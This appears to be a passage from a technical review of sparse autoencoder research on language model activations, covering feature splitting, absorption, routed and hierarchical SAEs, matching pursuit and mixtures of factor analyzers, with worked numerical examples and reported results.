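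A native route removes this source of variation. In the Gemma dictionary of Bistras and Johnson, the language model's router is fixed, so the bank for expert 76 handles the same tokens in every run. A researcher would only have to match the 512 latents in that bank with the 512 in the same bank of another run. Bistras and Johnson trained the dictionary with three seeds but compared only explained variance, which was between 0.518 and 0.519 each time. The results of Ghosh and colleagues show that reconstructions can be about equally good even when few latents match. Bistras and Johnson also did not measure how many latents were duplicated across banks.

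## Feature splitting and absorption, with and without routing

One concept may occupy several latents because different experts contain copies of it. A concept can also occupy several latents in an ordinary SAE, usually because training pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few latents.

### Four ways to divide a concept

A small dictionary might have a latent that fires on every word beginning with S. A wider dictionary might replace it with one latent for words with a capital S and another for words with a lowercase s. This is called feature splitting, and each new latent has a sensible meaning. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair for the letter L in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Splitting can remove the general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka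 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the model's behaviour may depend on punctuation in general.

In feature absorption, the general latent for words starting with S remains but misses some cases. It fires on "sun" and "sister" but not on "short", because a latent for the word "short" fires instead. In arbitrary splitting, two latents divide the S words along a boundary that doesn't match any concept. In duplication, the two latents are nearly identical.

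| | Latent A fires on | Latent B fires on | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "Sun", "Short" | "sun", "short" | Capitalisation |
| Absorption | S words except "short" | "short" | B also writes the "starts with S" direction |
| Arbitrary splitting | Some S words | The other S words | No concept |
| Duplication | Any S word it is scored on | Any S word it is scored on | None, except perhaps the route |

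Arbitrary splits are hard to notice because each latent can look fine when examined alone. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers inspect an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. One researcher found a latent that fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fired only on "state". Both had accurate descriptions, and the researcher noticed the odd boundary only when comparing them. Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting. The split is also absorption if the "state" latent writes both the direction for the word itself and the direction for "starts with sta".

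The three researchers ended up with 57, 18 and 42 such latents, well under 1% of the dictionary. These are probably undercounts. The researchers labelled only 14 to 26 of them by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. They caught only 23% to 44% of the cases in a reference set that one of the paper's authors labelled more slowly with help from a language model. The tool also excluded pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below a threshold (0.40 by default), so it could miss an absorbing latent that points mostly in another direction.

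### Why absorption pays

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can lower an SAE's training loss without harming reconstruction. Let f₁ = (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ = (0, 1) the direction for "short". The word "sun" then has the activation (1, 0). "Short" has the activation (1, 1), because it always starts with S. The SAE has two latents with ReLU encoders and no offsets, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

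Latent 1: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

Latent 2: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

With δ = 0.5, latent 1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on "short" and latent 2 scores 1, so the reconstruction is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 1), which is exact. On "sun", latent 1 scores 1 and latent 2 scores 0, which is also exact. Both reconstructions are exact for every δ, because latent 2 supplies whatever latent 1 no longer contributes on "short".

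The sparsity penalty does depend on δ. It is proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which is 2 − δ on "short" and 1 on any other S word. If "short" makes up 5% of tokens and other S words 20%, this sum averages 0.05(2 − δ) + 0.20 per token.

| δ | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | Reconstruction of "short" | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.275 |
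| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.250 |

The table slightly overstates the benefit of absorption, because latent 2's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length 1.41 as δ rises. Many SAEs fix that length at 1. Latent 2 would then need a value of 1.41 on "short", and full absorption would lower the penalty from 0.300 to 0.271 instead of 0.250.

A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places whenever "short" appears, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic concepts. The routed SAEs described earlier also use TopK, so the same incentive exists inside their experts.

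The proof compares solutions within one family and does not show that training will reach the one with the lowest loss, though it did in small experiments. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four concepts in 50 dimensions, using the same frequencies as in the example above. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the pattern for δ = 1.

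Absorption was partial in less tidy data. When the general concept varied in strength, its latent fired at only 0.22 on inputs that contained both concepts at strength 1, and not at all when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption also occurred without perfect nesting. When the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both.

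### Absorption in trained language models

The "short" example comes from the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its latent 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. To find the "starts with S" direction independently of the SAE, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

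They then tested whether the language model uses that component by asking it for the word's first letter and removing one latent at a time. Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other latent. Removing it had little effect once they had deleted the probe's direction from it. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that would normally be labeled "short".

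To count such cases, they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if one latent had a clearly larger causal effect than all others and that latent's direction had some overlap with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. No SAE latent detected words starting with S as well as the probe did, and changing the sparsity didn't make detection reliable. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to miss these words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to fire on other words too.

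The absorption rate is conservative because it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the original word's activation has little effect. All the measurements concern spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. Rates could be quite different for a concept such as deception, which has no such answer key.

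### What a wider dictionary adds

If wider dictionaries only split concepts, a small dictionary would be a coarse but complete summary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents between SAEs of different widths, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

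They called a latent from the wider SAE novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower SAE, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding a novel latent to the narrower SAE tended to reduce the error, while adding a reconstruction latent tended to increase it because the same information was then counted twice. They therefore used each reconstruction latent to replace its closest counterparts in the narrower SAE.

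Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE has about 18% less error than the smallest, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latent in the smallest SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the "make sure" latent fires, the smallest SAE's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the second-smallest's.

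When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. Most of the unmatched latents in larger SAEs therefore come from the extra width rather than from random variation between training runs, which means the smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

Wider dictionaries also have the opposite problem, because their latents may be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" need only one active. Training for sparsity favours the nine, even though the colours and shapes are independent.

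To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It represented each direction with an average of four out of 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Absorption would produce the capital-E component if the Einstein latent fired on "Einstein" in place of a first-letter latent.

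The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to identify that latent among five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to choose correctly. Because 45% of the variance is unexplained, the "Einstein" latent may also have a component specific to Einstein. The meta-latents resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width, which supports the view that many latents in wide dictionaries combine simpler directions.

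Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary width that suits their task. With a router, the number of experts and the boundaries between them also affect which latents exist and how finely the dictionary divides each concept.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Training favors absorption because only the complete dictionary has to reconstruct the activation. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) removes much of that incentive without a router, by training nested dictionaries together. The smallest uses the first m₁ latents, the next uses the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The loss sums the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries.

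In the example with "short", suppose the smallest dictionary contains only latent 1. Without absorption, it reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. With full absorption, latent 1 does not fire, so the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. If latent 1 fires at 1 − δ, the error is 1 + δ², while the sparsity penalty, with weight λ, falls by λδ. The total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. If λ is 0.1, latent 1 still fires at 0.95 on "short", so a little absorption remains but the large gap is gone.

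The nested loss can also distort the general latent. The smallest dictionary has no latent for "short", so tilting latent 1's decoder direction towards that word can reduce that dictionary's error. With the frequencies above and no sparsity penalty, the best direction for latent 1 is about (1, 0.11) instead of (1, 0). The full dictionary then has a small error on every S word except "short".

Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on a synthetic tree of concepts. In a standard SAE, general latents stopped firing when the more specific latents under them fired, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree with only slight overlap between directions. They also found absorption in standard SAEs for a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired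 on "Lily", which had its own latent.

On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard SAEs and were better at detecting and removing particular concepts. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, and they took modestly longer to train. That tradeoff seems good for someone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Explained variance is a poor way to choose between the two designs, because absorption improves a standard SAE's reconstruction at a given L0.

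### When absorption is optimal, and whether training gets there

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived a threshold for a different kind of absorption, in which the general direction replaces the specific ones. An input contains n members of a family, such as several fruits. Each member's direction is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and its own distinctive part of length α. Using one latent per member gives no error and costs λn, where λ is now the price of each active latent. Using only the shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²n. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

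λ > α²n / (n − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 for two members and 0.31 for five. A single member has no threshold, because the shared latent saves nothing. First letters fall under this case because a token is only one word at a time, so the formula doesn't explain why the "starts with S" latent misses "short". Zhang and colleagues distinguish their notion from Chanin and colleagues' for related reasons.

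They also argue, less rigorously, that the threshold for a Matryoshka SAE is α², which is 0.25 in this example and lower than the ordinary threshold for every n. Nested training may therefore protect general latents but make specific ones easier to lose.

The evidence for the threshold is mixed. Calculations on synthetic data agreed with the formula in all 30 settings, but this mainly checks the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a measure of how far the dictionary favoured the shared direction correlated with the prediction on held-out families (−0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11; a negative correlation was expected). Zhang and colleagues developed this measure after their preregistered measure turned out to depend mostly on family size.

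Knowing the optimal dictionary may not be enough to predict what training produces. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on 256 synthetic concepts in 64 dimensions, with some concepts nested inside others. An existing proof shows that the best dictionary for two nested concepts has one latent for the general concept and one for the combination, as in full absorption. None of 200 training runs produced a combined latent, and none recovered the 256 concepts. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result.

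These runs show that an SAE can reconstruct data almost perfectly while finding almost none of the true concepts. For a typical concept, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. Between 23% and 48% of the latents were active at once, at least ten times the true density. SAEs for language models usually have under 1% active, so the runs provide little evidence about how common absorption is in practice.

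### Splits that a router creates

A routed SAE has boundaries between experts that an unrouted SAE lacks. The router sets these boundaries for all the latents in an expert at once, so they may not suit every concept.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) contains a formal model of splitting that fits this case well, although it isn't specific to routing. In the model, several latents replace a single latent with decoder direction d and value z. Each new latent has the same direction d, and takes the value z on its own part of the inputs and zero elsewhere, so their contributions still add up to zd. In a Switch SAE, the router can supply the partition, so the latents don't need different encoder directions. Duplication then becomes hard to tell apart from arbitrary splitting, because two identical "starts with S" latents in different experts divide the S words according to where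 the router sends them.

Load balancing makes some of these cuts unavoidable. In the worked example, 25% of tokens are S words. A perfectly balanced router with 16 experts sends 6.25% of tokens to each, so the S words must go to at least four experts. Any concept present in more than one token in 16 must also be split across experts.

Some evidence suggests that routers split real concepts across experts. Xu and colleagues ran 1,500 past-tense verbs through their models. The verbs were spread widely across the experts when one expert was active per token, but a few experts handled most of them when two or more were active. Running several experts may therefore reduce this kind of splitting, although it also gives each token more chances to reach the same expert.

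A router can produce something like absorption too. Suppose it sends "short" to one expert and every other S word to another. Inside the expert that receives "short", the directions f₁ and f₂ always occur together, so a single latent with direction f₁ + f₂ reconstructs both, and a separate "starts with S" latent would add nothing. The "starts with S" latent in the other expert never fires on "short", because that expert never receives it.

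The pattern of firing is the same as under full absorption, but the encoder may differ. An absorbed latent has the encoder direction f₁ − f₂, which gives "short" a score of 0. In the routed case, the encoder direction could be f₁, which gives "short" a score of 1 if a researcher computes it afterwards. Like any non-candidate's score, this is only suggestive.

Routing's overall effect on absorption is hard to predict. Chanin and colleagues' results suggest that narrow dictionaries show less absorption, and a single expert is narrow. Absorption could still increase because an expert that receives a restricted range of text can use many of its latents for individual words, and concepts that occur separately in the whole dataset may always occur together in the text it receives.

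### Telling a sub-concept from a route

When routing splits a feature between experts, the parts can have sensible descriptions. Suppose a router sends expert A 450 lowercase and 50 capitalised words starting with S, and sends expert B 50 lowercase and 450 capitalised ones. If both experts have the same "starts with S" latent, expert A's latent will fire on 500 words, 90% of them lowercase. A reader would probably label it "lowercase s", and that label would score well on randomly chosen examples.

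The 100 words that went to the less usual expert are the informative ones. If expert A's latent detects lowercase letters, it will not fire on the 50 capitalised words that expert A received, whereas it will fire on them if it detects any S word. This test needs no retraining and uses each latent only on inputs for which it was a candidate. The test fails only if the route and the proposed sub-concept match exactly.

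Retraining provides further evidence. A real sub-concept should reappear with another random seed, with a different number of experts, and in an unrouted SAE of the same width, whereas a boundary created by the router should move or disappear. Unrouted SAEs can also split concepts arbitrarily, so finding the same split in one of them would not be decisive.

If two latents have the same decoder direction, the reconstruction preserves no distinction between them for later layers to use. If their directions differ, and swapping them changes the model's output in a way that fits their labels, the split is more likely to reflect a distinction the model uses.

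No published study appears to have measured absorption in a Switch SAE or a Scale SAE. Mudide and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report duplicates but not absorption rates, and SAEBench includes an absorption test but doesn't cover any routed designs. *Tree SAE* (2026) is the closest case. It applies Chanin and colleagues' tests for splitting and absorption to an SAE whose latents form a hierarchy.

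Those tests would give misleading results if applied unchanged to a routed SAE. The splitting test adds latents to a classifier one at a time and counts a split whenever the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. Suppose eight experts each have a perfect copy of the "starts with S" latent and receive equal shares of the S words. One copy gives an F1 score of 0.22, two give 0.40, and all eight give 1. Every step exceeds 0.03, so the test would count an eight-way split even though the latent was only duplicated. *Tree SAE* counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4, so none of the eight copies would qualify.

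The absorption test needs a similar correction. When the main latents miss an S word, the researcher should record whether the router selected an expert containing any of them. If it did, and another latent in that expert supplied the "starts with S" direction, the miss is absorption in the original sense. If it did not, the router caused the miss, and the researcher should count it separately. Running the corrected test on a Switch SAE and a TopK SAE of equal width and L0 would show whether routing makes latents less reliable detectors, and how much of the difference is due to the router's choice of expert.

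## Features defined within a parent concept or a region

In a Switch SAE, a latent can fire only if the router picks its expert, and an expert has no obvious meaning until someone studies the texts it receives. Other methods use conditions that are easier to describe. A latent may be available only when a more general latent is active, or an axis may apply only inside one region of activation space. The narrower feature is incomplete without its condition, just as "the short-legged one" is incomplete until the listener knows the subject is dogs.

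### "Corgi" as "dog" plus a remainder

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes such an SAE, based on a geometric result by Park and colleagues. According to that result, a language model represents a category such as "dog" with a direction that separates dogs from everything else and a low-dimensional subspace that has a point for each breed. The vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for "corgi given dog", which contains only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

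The hierarchical SAE copies this structure. Its top level is a TopK SAE whose latents act as parents, and each parent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child latents. For an activation x, the top level scores every parent and keeps the k highest. For each active parent, the SAE then maps x into a subspace of four or eight dimensions, scores that parent's children there and keeps the best one. The reconstruction adds up both levels:

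x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx))

The sum runs over the active parents. Parent j has value zⱼ and decoder direction dⱼ. The matrix Vⱼ maps the activation into the parent's subspace, and Uⱼ maps the child's contribution back.

In a two-dimensional example, let "dog" have the direction (1, 0), "corgi given dog" (0, 1) and "poodle given dog" (0, −1). A corgi has the activation (2, 1) and a poodle (2, −1). For the corgi, the parent contributes (2, 0) and the child adds (0, 1). If the parent isn't in the top k, the SAE doesn't score the child. The subspaces of different parents can overlap, so the meaning of (0, 1) depends on the parent. Under a "car" parent, a child with the same direction might mean "convertible".

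Good reconstruction alone would not make the parents meaningful. The "dog" latent could write next to nothing and leave its children to write (2, 1) and (2, −1), in which case it would be only a switch. Muchane and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss, the error that remains when the parents reconstruct the activation alone:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖²

They set β to 0.1. A parent that writes nothing leaves a squared error of 5 on either breed, which adds 0.5 to the loss. If it writes (2, 0) instead, the error falls to 1 and adds 0.1. The full loss also includes small penalties for overlap between parents and for the size of the latents' values. Removing these penalties in a smaller test made no obvious difference to the hierarchies.

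### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a billion residual-stream activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The top level kept 32 parent latents per token. In one version, about 16,000 parents had 16 children each, or 262,000 in total, but only the 512 children of the active parents were candidates for a given token. Scoring the parents takes about 38 million multiplications per token and the lower level adds about 0.6 million, whereas scoring every child directly would take about 600 million.

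Across the sizes tested, the hierarchical SAE explained more variance than a standard TopK SAE and disturbed the language model's predictions less. With 64 children per parent, it matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. Some of this gain may come from having more active latents, because 32 parents with one child each give 64 active latents, twice as many as a standard SAE with k = 32. A comparison at equal L0 would show how much the hierarchy contributes.

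The evidence on interpretability consists mostly of examples. One parent feature responds to mentions of marriage, including Serbian "svadba" and Hindi "shaadi", and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage. Another responds to question words and has children for "what", "where" and "who". Muchane and colleagues did not use general automated scores, which they consider misleading for abstract latents.

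On SAEBench's first-letter test, the hierarchical SAE had less absorption than the standard SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. This may be because a child doesn't take one of the k places from its parent.

They also looked for latents that duplicate each other across languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. On average, the English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the standard one. The overlap was 0.7 to 0.9 latents higher in the hierarchical SAE for all six language pairs, so the hierarchy reduced duplication only modestly.

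*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used a similar design in image classifiers, where it could check the discovered concepts against labels left out of training. In synthetic kitchen scenes, a parent might match "apple" and its child "red apple". The classifier predicted the narrower concepts about as well as the broader ones, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.79 against 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These averages cover only discovered concepts that matched some label with a score above 0.7, so they describe only the successful cases.

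### When the parent is wrong

In a hierarchical SAE, errors at the top level carry over to the levels below. If the "dog" latent fails to fire on a corgi, the SAE also misses the breed, even if the activation clearly encodes it. Absorption can cause this failure because the top level is still a TopK SAE, which might learn a separate "corgi" parent that fires in place of "dog".

The extra loss term doesn't guarantee that a parent points towards the general concept. In the example, the direction that minimises this term is (1, 0) if corgis and poodles are equally common. If 90% of the dogs in the training data are corgis, it is (0.92, 0.40), which is 23 degrees from "dog" but 3 degrees from "corgi". The children would correct the difference, so the reconstruction could still be exact. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction error would not notice that the "dog" latent had become mostly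 a corgi latent.

The threshold that Zhang and colleagues derived implies that whether a parent is present can depend on the researcher's sparsity setting as well as on the language model. The hierarchical SAE reduces the trade-off between general and specific latents, because each active parent comes with a child that doesn't take up another of the k places.

*Tree SAE* provides more direct evidence that a latent can be assigned the wrong parent. Researchers had treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active almost every time the other was. By that criterion, a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words. Another latent, which had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of tokens, also counted as a parent of unrelated latents.

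In a gated SAE, every parent meets this criterion automatically, since a child can't fire without its parent. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition. A linear probe finds the direction that marks the child's concept in the activations. The pair's score is the lower of this direction's cosine similarities with the child's and the parent's decoder directions. In the example, the full "corgi" direction has a cosine of 0.89 with "dog" and 0.45 with "corgi given dog", so the pair scores 0.45. A parent perpendicular to "corgi" would give a score of zero.

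The SAE in *Tree SAE* assigns parents during training and periodically reassigns latents that have stopped firing. On GPT-2 small, more of its parent-child pairs met both conditions than those of TopK or Matryoshka SAEs, but some still failed, and unusually many latents never fired. Luo and colleagues, whose work Plascencia summarises, also learn the links between parents and children during training. Muchane and colleagues did not run a test like the one in *Tree SAE*, so it is unclear how many of their 16,000 parents are real generalisations of their children.

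### Conditioning on what is already explained

An SAE can also make each latent depend on the latents it has already chosen. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) does this with matching pursuit. Its encoder picks latents one at a time, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but it doesn't recalculate the values of earlier ones.

In the toy SAE from the first section, the centred activation is (3, 2). Latent 3 matches best, with a value of 3.4, and leaves a remainder of (0.96, −0.72). Latent 1 matches this remainder best, with a value of 0.96, whereas the ordinary encoder gives it 3. The squared error is 0.52, compared with 4.68 when TopK uses the same two latents.

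Every latent remains a candidate at every step, but its value depends on the earlier choices. The 0.96 is the amount of the direction (1, 0) left after latent 3 has accounted for its part. Without latent 3 in the dictionary, latent 1 would have a value of 3 on the same activation.

After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, so the method suits hierarchies in which the specific part is perpendicular to the general part, as "corgi given dog" is to "dog" in the example. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the error never increases from one step to the next.

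Costa and colleagues tested the matching-pursuit SAE on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE separated parents from children but made siblings point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities between siblings, unless the siblings were very similar. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations better than other SAEs at the same sparsity.

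Results on language are less favourable. *Tree SAE* found that, on GPT-2 small, the matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than a TopK SAE on splitting and absorption, and its latents were harder to interpret. One possible reason is that concepts in language do not follow the synthetic tree's perpendicular structure closely enough. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold everywhere, and they present their SAE as a way to study such structure rather than as a generally better design.

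### A region's centre plus a local offset

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) defines features within regions of activation space. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers, is a statistical model from the 1990s that describes data as a set of overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and its own few axes of variation. These regions follow where activations concentrate, whereas those of the polytope lens follow where neurons switch on or off.

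An activation from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, and the columns of Wₖ are its local axes, called loadings. The coordinates along these axes, z, follow a standard normal distribution. The noise ε has a separate variance in each dimension, and these variances form the diagonal matrix Ψ, which all regions share. Region k is therefore a Gaussian distribution with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

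The probability that x came from region k, called the region's responsibility, follows from Bayes' theorem:

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σᵢ πᵢN(x; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

N is the Gaussian density and πₖ is region k's share of all activations under the model. The responsibilities act as a router. Training adjusts the centres, axes, noise and shares to make the observed activations as probable as possible, with no sparsity penalty.

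Suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0) and one axis, (3, 0), while region B has its centre at (7, 1) and one axis, (0, 3). The noise variance is 1 in both dimensions, and the regions are equally common. Region A then has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region B has the reverse. The table gives the results for the point x = (4, 0).

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from the centre | (4, 0) | (−3, −1) |
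| Ordinary distance | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Squared distance, scaled by variance | 16/10 + 0/1 = 1.6 | 9/1 + 1/10 = 9.1 |
| Responsibility | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Local coordinate | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Reconstruction from this region | (3.6, 0) | (7, 0.1) |

The activation is closer to B's centre, but it almost certainly belongs to A because it lies along A's axis. The model represents it as "region A, 1.2 units along the axis". The same coordinate in region B would represent a move in a perpendicular direction, so interpreting a coordinate requires knowing its region.

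### Why single axes are not identified

When a region has two or more axes, the data determine the subspace they span but not the axes themselves. Let Q be a rotation. Replacing W with WQ and z with Qᵀz leaves every offset unchanged, because WQQᵀz = Wz. The covariance also stays the same:

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The rotated coordinates still follow a standard normal distribution, so the likelihood, responsibilities and reconstruction of every activation are unchanged. No amount of data can therefore distinguish between the two sets of axes.

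For example, suppose a region in three dimensions has the axes (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees in the coordinate space gives (1.41, 0.71, 0) and (−1.41, 0.71, 0). Both pairs imply variances of 4 and 1 in the first two dimensions and no correlation between them. An offset of (2, 1, 0) has the coordinates (1, 1) with the original pair and (1.41, 0) with the rotated pair. If a researcher had named the original axes "genre" and "medium", each rotated axis would mix genre and medium, and the rotated pair would fit just as well.

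An SAE generally lacks this freedom because it limits how many latents are active, and a rotation usually changes that number. A researcher could fix the axes of a factor analyzer with an extra rule, such as putting the direction of greatest variance first, but that direction may not correspond to a concept. Giving up on single directions may also be realistic, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs repeatedly, unstable latents often belonged to subspaces that recurred across runs.

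Shafran and colleagues label individual axes as semantic or syntactic, even though these axes are only one of infinitely many equivalent sets. Their human annotators agreed only weakly on the labels, with an average κ of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The annotators agreed perfectly on whether a region was broad or narrow, but the sample had only 29 regions.

### What the regions contain

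Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave every region ten axes and trained each mixture on 100 million activations. Some regions were broad, such as one covering film and television genres. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose axes separated sports leagues from historic registers and government bodies. Mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones, especially in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions were broad even with 32,000.

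A broad concept could also cover several regions. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For each of 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, a language model judged whether each of the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%.

In Shafran and colleagues' measurements, the largest mixture had a lower squared error than the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma (4.48 against 4.60) and layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023). The SAE was better at the other two layers. The first two results contradict their statement that SAEs reconstruct activations better in every setting. Replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centre, with no offset, gave an error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mixture's, so the local axes improve the reconstruction.

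### Locating variables and steering the model

Localisation tests check whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. The experimenter copies that part from one prompt into another and sees whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some tasks concern facts about a place, such as its continent, and another concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

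| Task | SAE | One factor analyzer | Mixture | Supervised method (DAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | Same as mixture | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 35.0 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | Same as mixture | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 34.8 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE in every case. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training texts instead of using the large mixtures described above. The SAEs were general-purpose, so the mixtures' advantage may come partly from better-matched data.

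The column for a single factor analyzer shows the effect of having regions. Regions made no difference for facts about places, where one factor analyzer did equally well, but they mattered a great deal for multiple choice. The local axes also mattered for multiple choice, where accuracy on Gemma fell from 80% to 39% when the method could use only the centres. The case for local geometry therefore depends mainly on the multiple-choice results.

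To steer the model, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ. With SAEs, they added a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation. GPT-4o-mini then rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. On Gemma, the mixture's median score was about twice that of the SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher, although the mixture did poorly at layer 8. The mixture's text was usually slightly less fluent than the SAEs', and prompting the model worked better than either method.

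These results show that a centre is a good target for steering, but they are weaker evidence that the region around it is a natural unit. Moving halfway to a centre replaces half of the original activation with an average from texts on the chosen topic. This could steer the model even if the region's boundaries were arbitrary.

### The finding that 75% of active latents did not fit

Shafran and colleagues also report that, on average, 75% of an activation's active SAE latents were not directly interpretable from the context. They decomposed 50 activations from a general text collection with each method, then used a language model to judge whether the public description of each active latent was relevant to the token and its surrounding text. The model's judgements agreed substantially with those of graduate students on 100 such cases (κ = 0.61). When the researchers weighted the parts of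 each decomposition by the size of their contributions, the interpretable share was 29% for SAEs and 96% for the mixture.

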